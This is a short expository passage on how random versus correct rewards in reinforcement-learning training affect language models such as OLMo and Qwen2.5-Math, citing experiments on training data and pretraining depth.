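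When random rewards fail, that doesn't show that truthful ones create abilities. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, OLMo2-7B improved substantially with correct rewards but not with random ones, yet the correct rewards may only have helped it choose between methods it already had. The effect of random rewards also depends heavily on the training questions. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it was trained on 10,000 varied chat prompts, they barely helped on one benchmark and hurt performance on another. Training an OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems cut its accuracy on school-level mathematics from 86 to about 32 per cent.

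How much truthful rewards help also depends on the starting model. Mao and colleagues gave the same correct rewards to two saved versions of OLMo, the second with more pretraining than the first, that both scored 3.5 per cent on newly generated arithmetic. The best run reached 8.5 per cent from the first version and 55 per cent from the second. Since the rewards and starting scores were the same, the difference probably comes from what the second model had learned in its extra pretraining.
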